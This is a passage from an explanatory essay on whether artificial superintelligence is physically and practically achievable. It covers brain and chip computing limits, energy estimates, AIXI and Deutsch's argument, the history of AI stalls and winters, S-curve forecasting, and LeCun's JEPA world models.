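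Signals also have further to travel in larger brains. A thicker axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, is faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and makes the signal only about 40 percent faster. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but their thinner axons would misfire more often. A neuron starts a signal by opening ion channels, tiny valves that heat can also open at random. A normal axon has enough channels for these accidents to average out, but a very thin one has so few that a single accident can trigger a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times. Simon Laughlin, another neuroscientist, concludes that some of the brain's axons are close to the physical limit.

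These limits apply to neurons, so they don't show that human intelligence is near the maximum possible. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals share the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that this design has little room left for improvement. But evolution could only modify what already existed, while engineers can choose other materials.

Those materials differ greatly in speed. AI Impacts cites Nick Bostrom's comparison of a neuron, which fires at most a few hundred times a second, with a modern processor, which runs through about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at up to a few hundred metres a second and light at 300 million, about a million times as fast. At 150 metres a second, a signal takes a millisecond to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine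 the size of a small country could have no more internal delay than a brain.

These ratios do not mean that a machine would think a million times faster. A neuron does much more in one firing than a processor does in one tick. The brain's neurons also all work at once, while a chip has to reuse the same circuits for different parts of a large network. A fairer comparison is the total computing that a brain and a machine can each do.

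### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with computing power. An LLM can take in several books within seconds. Faster chips let it think faster, and more chips let it follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet. An AI can also move to a new computer when the old one wears out.

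AI's most important advantage over people may be that it can be copied. Training another surgeon takes years, but once one AI had learned the job, its owner could make a thousand copies of it. The copies could then pool their experience by exchanging complete records of what they had seen and done, or even the adjustments that training makes to their parameters. People have to put what they know into words, which their colleagues then have to interpret.

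These advantages all come from running on digital hardware, so a successor to LLMs would have them too. They are the main reason Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs count. They also acknowledge disadvantages. Analogue computing, which the brain partly relies on, could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can take in and communicate so little. A machine without that bottleneck might never have to form such models. LLMs have picked up many human abstractions from human text, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

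### Superhuman results in single fields

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, and its AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Go is the clearer evidence of room above human ability, because people had studied the game for thousands of years, with professional players and schools, and the best of them were still well short of what was possible. Long effort by talented people therefore does not show that a field is close to its limit.

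AlphaGo is much weaker evidence about general ability. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. A program can't practice running a company that way. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, but that was never a reason to expect them to soon be superhuman at everything else.

The results of 2026 are better evidence, because many of them came from general-purpose models. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can break down in finite time. They also mention an AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and one that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. One type of system can evidently exceed human ability in several fields,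 but these are again fields where answers are easy to check. It is harder to know whether there is as much room above human ability in matters of judgement, partly because there is no agreed way to score judgement that is better than an expert's.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, however good the hardware. Computers erase bits constantly. Adding two numbers and keeping only the total, for instance, destroys the information about which two numbers they were. The minimum is

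E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device with a budget of 20 watts, a generous figure for the human brain, has 20 joules to spend each second. It can therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

To compare that with a brain, we need to estimate how much computing a brain does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One is to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another is to take a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scale up. A third uses Landauer's principle to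 set an upper bound. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are enough to match the brain. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. The range is wide because neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's detail matters.

If each operation erased roughly a thousand bits, which is a guess, a perfectly efficient 20-watt computer could do 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 7,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A machine could also use far more than 20 watts.

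Today's chips are far from the Landauer limit. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, based on the performance rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. That roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts. On the same assumption of a thousand bits erased per operation, the Landauer limit would allow about 350,000 times as many operations with that much power. Engineers may never get close to the limit, but physics leaves a lot of room for better hardware.

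### Problems that stay hard for any machine

For some problems, extra computing power helps little. If each item added to a scheduling problem doubles the work of finding the best schedule, a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. But like the theorems about learning, such limits usually concern the hardest cases, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate answers that are good enough to use often take far less work. An ASI could be much better than people at finding good approximate answers.

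Similar arithmetic limits forecasts of chaotic systems. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days. This may leave little room for improvement in long-range prediction of economies and societies, however intelligent the forecaster. An ASI would also have to run real-world experiments where simulation is too imprecise. A trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, though a more intelligent researcher could choose better trials and run more of them at once.

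None of these limits is at human level. Genewein and colleagues also point out that the limits rarely settle practical questions, such as whether an ASI could cure ageing.

### AIXI, the theoretical ceiling

The best-understood theoretical limit on general intelligence is an imaginary agent called AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, who also worked on the DeepMind report. It acts in a world whose rules it does not know, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It does this in four steps:

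1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world. An environment is a program that determines what happens after each action and how much reward follows.
2. It starts by favouring simple hypotheses. If the shortest program for one environment is ten bits longer than the shortest program for another, it begins with about a thousandth (2⁻¹⁰) of the probability.
3. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight.
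4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over all the remaining hypotheses. It explores when it expects the information to pay off later, and stops when it has learned enough.

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned this into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn there. AIXI has the highest possible score. An agent built for one task may still beat it at that task, but no agent does better on average.

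Nobody can build AIXI, because it is incomputable. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and the halting problem means it could not always tell which ones ever finish. Computable programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the simplest versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal gain.

AIXI shows that intelligence, measured this way, is a continuum that extends beyond human level. It is much weaker evidence about how far above people a real machine could get. The score averages over all computable worlds, and people might be closer to the best possible performance in our world. AIXI also has unlimited computation, which no real machine has.

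### Could today's chips run a superintelligence?

Passing the DeepMind test with 30,000 experts and ten years requires doing more than 300,000 expert-years of work in about one year. If each copy of a human-level AI worked at human speed, that would take about 300,000 copies. If the copies ran around the clock, about a quarter as many would be enough, but the larger figure leaves a margin.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the 300,000 copies would need 3 × 10²⁰ in total, or about 300,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of 12 million H100s by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in total capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the mid-2025 total would reach about 31 million by mid-2026. The copies would use about 1 percent of that, roughly the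 capacity of a single data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis.

The result depends heavily on Carlsmith's range:

| Operations per second to match one brain | H100-equivalents for 300,000 copies | Compared with all AI chips sold by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, the low end of the range Carlsmith finds plausible | 3,000 | 0.01 percent |
| 10¹⁵, his central estimate | 300,000 | 1 percent |
| 10¹⁷, the high end of that range | 30 million | Nearly all of them |
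| 10²¹, which he thinks is very probably enough | 300 billion | About 10,000 times as many |

Over most of the range, the world already has enough raw computing power. But the estimate leaves out several other requirements, most importantly software. Carlsmith stresses that his figures assume the right program, which may be very hard to create. Training it would also take far more computing power than running it. One image-recognition network he cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. If LLMs stalled, developers would lack this software, and more chips would not necessarily help them find it.

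Chips also rarely reach their rated speed on real work, because data has to move between memory and processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls its H100-equivalents an imperfect measure for similar reasons. Epoch AI has since built an index that accounts for memory and communication, but in a test on one large model, a leading Nvidia chip reached only about half the predicted throughput, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). An error of that size matters much less than the uncertainty about the brain.

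How well the copies would work together is more uncertain. A research field benefits from people who disagree and have different backgrounds, while 300,000 copies of one system might all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues say that the behaviour of large groups of AIs is poorly understood. Experiments would also limit the copies, since no number of them can finish a five-year trial in one year. A group of human-level copies would therefore pass the test most easily on problems that depend mainly on thinking, such as mathematics and software.

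### Would superintelligence need too much energy?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that an ASI built with current technology would need more electricity than any country could generate. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons takes 270 kilowatts, so a human brain with 100 billion would take 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also runs about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, and they multiply by that as well. They conclude that brains are 2.7 × 10¹³ times as energy-efficient as computers. (The inputs they give lead to about a quarter of that, which makes little difference to the argument.) Their equation is

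E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

E(brain) is 12 watts and f is the efficiency ratio. G is the number of people the ASI has to match, and s is how far it must surpass them. The paper sets G at 8 billion and s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output. If the ASI had to surpass only one person, the figure would be 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

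The problem is the efficiency ratio, which measures how inefficient it is to simulate biology. Stiefel and Coggan compare intelligence to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. Their method is like estimating a car's fuel use by simulating every muscle fibre of the ox. They anticipate this objection and reply that any machine as intelligent as a brain must do similarly complex computation, so simplified neurons will not be enough. That is an assumption, and LLMs are evidence against it, because they do a great deal of intellectual work with very simple artificial neurons.

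Measurements of AI energy use suggest a far smaller gap. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop it. A 12-watt brain uses that much in three minutes. A person might well need longer than that to write the same answer. But a chatbot's reply is easier work than an expert's, and AI agents use substantially more energy.

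The power needed to run the 300,000 copies provides another check. At one 1,000-watt chip each, they would draw 300 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that AI data centres were drawing 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which only 11.8 went to the chips. At the same ratio, the total would be about 750 megawatts, less than half the capacity of a Meta data centre due in early 2028. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the total would be 75 gigawatts, about 6 percent of US generating capacity.

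The objection would hold for today's chips if matching a brain took 10²¹ operations a second. The copies would then draw about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ watts, close to Stiefel and Coggan's lower figure. But the energy efficiency of chips has been doubling every two to three years. If that trend continued, making up a 600-fold shortfall would take nine or ten doublings, a delay of perhaps 20 to 30 years. The Landauer limit is far enough away to allow that many doublings. Stiefel and Coggan do not believe that ASI is impossible in principle, and they suggest that hardware closer to biology could solve the problem.

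### Are people already universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch doubts that there is any higher kind of intelligence for a machine to have. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any being could understand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
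2. If a superior mind could form some explanation, it would do so by a process that a general-purpose computer could carry out.
3. People can create new explanations without any fixed limit on the subject, and can extend their speed and memory with notes and computers.
4. Therefore no explanation is beyond people in principle, and a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory.

Deutsch's argument could be entirely right and still leave room for ASI, because ASI is defined by what a system gets done, and a difference in speed and memory can be decisive. Given enough time and paper, a person could work through every step of a chess program by hand, but in a timed game they would run out of time long before making the first move. Ostrovsky calculates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, the calculations for training one leading LLM would take 400 million years. Deutsch's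 argument is a greater problem for Chalmers's scale, which doesn't count speed.

There is also reason to doubt that machines could surpass people only in speed and memory. A program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually prove every provable theorem. It is universal in that sense, but useless because it spends nearly all its time on nonsense. Good mathematicians are better at choosing what to try. Two people may have similar memories and think equally fast, yet one finds in a week an idea that the other would not find in a lifetime. If a machine could be as far ahead of the first person as she is ahead of the second, most people would call that superior intelligence, even if anyone could follow the finished proof. Deutsch's argument is about what minds can eventually reach and does not limit how efficiently they get there.

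### Do returns to intelligence diminish?

Diminishing returns are a more practical worry. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit like the speed of light, but he expects each further addition of resources to improve them less. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar possibility for AI, in which each equal gain in ability takes a multiple of the effective compute needed for the last one. If each gain required ten times as much and effective compute grew tenfold a year, as it has recently, there would be one gain a year. If effective compute grew only through better hardware, at about 1.5 times a year, each gain would take nearly six years. Progress would be slow, but it could continue until hardware could no longer improve.

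More computing power can also be a poor substitute for better methods. Genewein and colleagues note that simply searching through more possibilities fails in almost every important field, including chess. The large gains came from programs that learned which possibilities to ignore. Diminishing returns are therefore a more serious problem during a plateau, when by definition nobody has found a much better method.

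The comparison between chimpanzees and people suggests that returns need not diminish everywhere. Our brains are only about three times as large as theirs, yet we have built cities and gone to the Moon. Language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge also explain part of the difference, since someone who grew up alone would achieve very little. But these advantages come from sharing what individuals learn, which digital systems could do better than people.

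Another version of the worry is that intelligence stops helping because data, experiments or chaos become the bottleneck. That is probably true of many tasks, and it could keep an ASI from being much better than people at, say, predicting elections years ahead. It is less of an obstacle to passing the DeepMind test, because the human experts face the same bottlenecks. Ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one, and 30,000 experts on a single problem would duplicate each other's work and wait for the same results. To pass, the machine has to get more out of its copies than people get out of their colleagues, in a tenth of the time. On problems that consist mostly of waiting, even a much more intelligent system would fail the time requirement.

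## What happened when earlier AI methods stalled?

If physics allows ASI, somebody still has to find a way to build it. AI researchers have had to look for a new method several times since the 1950s, and so far they have always found one, usually by returning to an older idea that had needed faster computers or more data. That is a reason to expect that a stall of LLMs would also end. But there are only a few cases, and neural networks spent most of the four decades before 2012 on the margins of the field.

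### Perceptrons and the turn to rules

The first method to stall was an ancestor of the LLM. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise images. *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes a crude 400-pixel camera that fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. Training strengthened or weakened the weights until the outputs fitted the examples. The New York Times called the machine the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

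In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book showing that a network with only one layer of weights can recognise very few kinds of pattern. The standard example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds up the weights of whichever inputs are on, and it switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It has to stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. It has to switch on when either input is on alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together exceed it as well, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on, so no amount of training can find weights that work in all four cases.

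A neural network with a middle layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One middle unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output switches on if the first unit is active and the second is not. But nobody in the 1960s knew how to train such a network. Many readers took Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were finished. Papert (1988) wrote that the book had demonstrated "something much less", a limit on one-layer networks.

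Most AI researchers were by then writing rules by hand. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1960 that within 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. Neural networks nearly disappeared from AI textbooks. A leading 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. Research on them continued mainly in engineering schools, under names such as pattern recognition.

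### Expert systems and the AI winters

Hand-written rules had their greatest commercial success in expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. An engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote some rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced it to the rule responsible and went back to the specialist. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into plans for the factory. It started with 480 rules. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

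But the rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. A small change in knowledge or practice could make a system obsolete. Cheaper desktop computers also undercut the specialised machines that many of these systems ran on, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes.

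In the 1980s Doug Lenat began work on Cyc, a project that tried to overcome the limits of hand-written rules by scaling them up. Cyc was supposed to hold an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge. Lenat estimated that writing it would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to some 30 million rules, but it is still nowhere near general intelligence. It is the closest historical parallel to a ceiling on LLMs, because people kept scaling up the same method and general ability did not follow.

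An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse. Histories usually describe two, one from 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 to somewhere between 1993 and 2000. Whether the first one happened is doubtful. The British government stopped supporting AI at most universities after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for a research council in 1973. In the United States, a 1969 law known as the Mansfield Amendment limited the Defense Department to research with direct military uses. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that defence funding for the three biggest American AI laboratories hardly shrank, although officials began to demand more reports and more tangible results. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership of the main American society for AI researchers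 rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

The second AI winter was a real downturn. US federal funding for AI research had risen from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, much of it from a programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on the programme's flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, and the programme's leaders later moved the money towards high-performance computing. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

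Large budgets had not prevented the slump. DARPA had planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on speech, vision, expert systems and the computers to run them. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a book about the programme, suggests that the results were mixed because many of the goals were premature. The slump helped researchers with unfashionable ideas. Haigh writes that as people lost faith in rule-based methods, the field became more open to different approaches, and methods based on probability gained ground.

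### Old ideas and faster computers

Speech recognition is the clearest example of a method that succeeded long after its invention. In the 1970s most researchers thought that a program needed knowledge of the world to make sense of a sentence. To parse "fruit flies like a banana", it would have to know that fruit flies exist. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, ignored meaning and relied on how likely words are to follow one another. They moved in 1975 to IBM, where their program took about an hour to decode one sentence. Other IBM researchers took a similar approach, and got much of the text they needed from 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust case. In 1997 the Bakers' own company released a program that transcribed ordinary speech on a home computer. The basic approach was more than twenty years old, but computers had become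 fast enough to use it.

For neural networks, the missing idea was a way to train the middle layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised one in 1986, although others had worked out versions of it earlier. It is called backpropagation, and it has four steps:

1. Run an example through the network and compare the output with the correct answer.
2. Work backwards from the output, one layer at a time, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error.
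3. Adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Repeat with many more examples.

LLM developers still use this method, but in the 1980s and 1990s computers were too slow and data too scarce for it to be useful except on small problems. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, trained networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used the technology. But neural networks soon fell out of fashion again, along with rules written by hand.

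Progress came quickly once computers were powerful enough. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech recognition, and within months they had matched a system the company had worked on for over a decade. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a deep neural network, in a photo-labelling competition. It ran on graphics chips, which are made for video games but are good at many simple calculations at once, and it beat specialised programs that other teams had refined for years. Researchers had improved the design of neural networks since 1986, but the core training method was the same.

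### The scaling wall of 2024

The most recent reported stall came in 2024, when the gains from larger pretraining runs seemed to be shrinking. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason soon restarted progress.

According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning had not worked earlier on long chains of reasoning because a model can learn from reward only if some of its attempts succeed. Before 2023, models made so many mistakes at each step that long chains almost never reached the right answer. Pretraining eventually made the steps reliable enough for reinforcement learning to work, just as faster computers had made backpropagation useful.

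Reasoning models brought large improvements on difficult science and math tests. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions that people with a PhD in the subject can mostly answer, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 70 percent in 2024, about as well as the PhDs. Its successor, o3, followed three months later and outscored them. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, o1 solved almost none of the problems and o3 solved a quarter.

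Gains from reinforcement learning came quickly, partly because developers had spent so little on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about $1 million of computing power for the reinforcement learning stage of its reasoning model R1, so its competitors could multiply that many times over, and they have now done so. Reinforcement learning already takes up most of the computing power used in training, so its share cannot grow much further.

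Pretraining kept working after its apparent stall in 2024. A much larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for why Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the trend. Developers had slowed the growth of pretraining because reward training was a better use of their computers. Reasoning models are also still LLMs. The episode is therefore good evidence that progress in one part of LLM development can make up for a slowdown in another, but it is little evidence about what would happen if LLM development as a whole stalled.

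Sutskever nevertheless expects that developers will need new ideas. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and those from 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling". He thinks the field is now returning to research, with much bigger computers. Transformer reports that in 2026 there was still little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working.

The dates in this comparison are approximate because deciding when a method stalled and when its successor took over is a matter of judgement.

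| Method | Length of the stall | What ended it | Did the winning idea already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer perceptrons | 17 years, 1969 to 1986 | A way to train networks with more layers | Partly: people knew about such networks, but no training method had caught on |
| Hand-written rules | About 5 years in language processing, and about 25 in AI as a whole, from 1987 | Computing power and data | Yes, statistical speech recognition from the 1970s and backpropagation from the 1980s |
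| Multi-layer neural networks | About 15 years, from the mid-1990s to 2012 | Graphics chips and large sets of labelled images | Mostly |
| Pretraining alone | Less than a year, in 2024 | Reward training on top of better pretrained models | Yes, reinforcement learning dates from at least the 1980s |

### Growth as a stack of S-curves

Many people conclude from this history that overall progress can continue even when individual methods stall. A single technology tends to improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. When one technology flattens out, another takes over, and the sequence of S-curves can look like smooth growth. If each new method has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and arrives ten years later, performance grows about tenfold every decade.

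80,000 Hours argues that a new source of progress in AI has recently appeared every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning or the transformer (the network design behind LLMs), about every ten years. It says this happens because researchers notice when one source is running out and look for others. The argument assumes that computing power and research talent keep growing, which is likely in a boom but much less certain after a stall.

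Air speed records are a good test, because they rose through several technologies and then stopped. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Scott Alexander's understanding of what happened. Aircraft went from propellers to turbojets and finally to ramjets, which use the plane's own speed instead of a fan to compress the air. Each engine improved until it reached its limit, which for ramjets was about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for something better, and regulators did not want to encourage it, so the record set by an American spy plane, the SR-71, in 1976 still stands. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but that flight did not count for the record because another aircraft had carried the X-15 into the air.

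So progress through a series of S-curves can end even when a faster machine is possible. ASI would probably attract more money than a faster aeroplane, because almost every business could use more intelligence, while few passengers would pay to fly at six times the speed of sound. But the example shows that technical possibility and past growth don't guarantee the next step, because someone also has to want it enough to pay for it.

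Computer chess kept improving while AI as a whole was out of favour. In the 1960s, MIT's program Mac Hack VI beat a ranked player in a tournament, according to Defense Media Network. In 1997, during the second winter, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The winters are hard to see in a graph of how well computers played over the years. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves, so each generation of faster chips made them stronger, whatever funders thought of AI.

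If LLMs stalled, some abilities might keep improving simply because chips did. This would not necessarily bring ASI closer. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the methods that made it strong did not lead to the general systems of the 2020s.

### Can anyone see a curve bending?

Forecasters are bad at judging when an S-curve will flatten. Alexander gives three examples. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates in various countries would level off, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency's yearly outlook kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off, but it continued at the same rate. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete and predicted that growth would soon slow. Newer models quickly exceeded the forecast.

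These mistakes have a mathematical reason. The standard S-curve, called the logistic curve, is almost identical to exponential growth in its early stages. At a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10 percent below the exponential curve it started out following. Ordinary noise in the data can hide a gap that small, so the same measurements may fit a ceiling just above the current level or one a thousand times higher.

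Alexander's examples are a good reason to distrust anyone who says LLMs are about to stall. But he picked them because the forecasters were wrong, and he does not count correct predictions that growth would slow. Anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2008 would have been badly wrong for years. More importantly, the examples concern whether growth will slow, and in a stall it already has.

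The idea of stacked S-curves doesn't determine how long a plateau will last. Growth looks smooth only if each new method arrives just as the old one stalls, as reasoning models did. By contrast, backpropagation arrived 17 years after *Perceptrons*, and no successor to the SR-71 has arrived in 50 years. For trends that nobody understands, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. This is a guess, and it can be applied to a plateau as easily as to a boom.

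### How much can a few cases prove?

The history of AI probably makes recovery look more reliable than it is. People tend to remember a flat period as a stall only if progress later resumed. Otherwise they think of the technology as mature, or forget about it. In the 1990s some researchers studied "artificial life", in which self-reproducing programs competed and evolved inside a computer. A 1996 textbook chapter ranked it, broadly defined, as one of the three main approaches to AI. It faded as a field, and hardly anyone now lists it among AI's stalls.

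The record of earlier stalls looks encouraging today partly because we are looking back from the middle of a boom. Someone looking back in 1999 would have seen expert systems discredited, neural networks out of fashion and attendance at AI conferences at its lowest.

Even without these biases, there would be very few cases. Leaving out 2024, when pretraining never really stopped working, there are three stalls, and all of them ended. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2), assuming that every possible success rate was equally likely beforehand. This gives 4/5. But deep learning ended both the stall of rules and the second stall of neural networks, so it may be fairer to count those as one case, which gives 3/4. Adding air speed to the two remaining cases as a failure lowers the estimate to 3/5. None of these estimates is very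 reliable, and they depend heavily on which cases are counted.

The next stall would also differ from the earlier ones. In the 1990s, the ideas that eventually won already existed and lacked mainly computing power and data. If LLMs stalled now, developers would have tens of millions of AI chips, so they could quickly test any existing idea that slow computers had held back. If one of them worked, the plateau might be short. If none did, developers would need an idea that nobody has had yet, and new ideas don't arrive on a fairly steady schedule as faster chips did.

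## What could replace language models, and how new would it have to be?

The best sign that a better method than LLMs exists is how little practice people need to learn something. Florida requires learners to drive for 50 supervised hours before they can get a licence, Transformer notes, and many teenagers can drive by then. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million real miles, and its driving model has covered billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have had over 130,000 times as much real practice. That ratio overstates the gap, because the cars could drive well long before they reached 200 million miles. But even a thousandth of those miles would be 130 times what the teenager needed. The teenager can also go on to learn plumbing or law, which Waymo's driving model can't do.

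The usual reply is that most of the teenager's training came from evolution. Babies only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face, without having been taught to. By the age of 16 a person has also spent nearly 90,000 waking hours watching objects move and controlling a body. On this view the 50 hours only complete a much longer training, and a fair comparison would count all of it.

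That explains part of the gap, but evolution can't have supplied the skill itself, because our distant ancestors didn't drive cars or do algebra. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which comes to about 750 megabytes, and only some of that concerns the brain. This is too little to hold much detailed knowledge, but it could easily specify a good way of learning, which is what AI developers would need to find. LLMs have had a long preparation too, in pretraining, yet they still can't pick up a new job in a few weeks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), argued in an interview summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that today's models generalise far worse than people do, which he considers one of their most basic problems.

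The brain therefore shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not how to achieve it. Several groups think they know where to look.

### Predicting the world instead of words

Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to build "world models" at a startup, AMI Labs. He thinks LLMs are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), and in September 2026 he repeated that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of a particular action. A robot reaching for a cup on a crowded table needs one to foresee that its elbow will knock over a vase.

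LeCun is moving away from text because language is already a compressed record of what people know. A network that predicts the next word has to model how people communicate, which is different from modelling the physical world. Video is closer to the physical world but full of useless detail. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a network trained to do so will waste most of its capacity.

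His answer is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, explains piece by piece. In outline, training works like this:

1. Hide part of an image or a video.
2. One network turns the visible part into a list of numbers, called a representation.
3. Another network does the same for the hidden part.
4. A third network predicts the second list from the first. Training reduces the error in that prediction and never asks for the missing pixels.

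Because only the lists have to match, the networks can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the tree. But they could also leave out everything by giving every picture the same list. The predictions would then be perfect, and the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. They first prevented it with engineering tricks. Newer versions instead penalise the networks unless the lists spread out evenly, so different pictures have to get different numbers.

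To control a robot, developers add a stage in which the model learns how actions change the representation. The model can then predict the results of several sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

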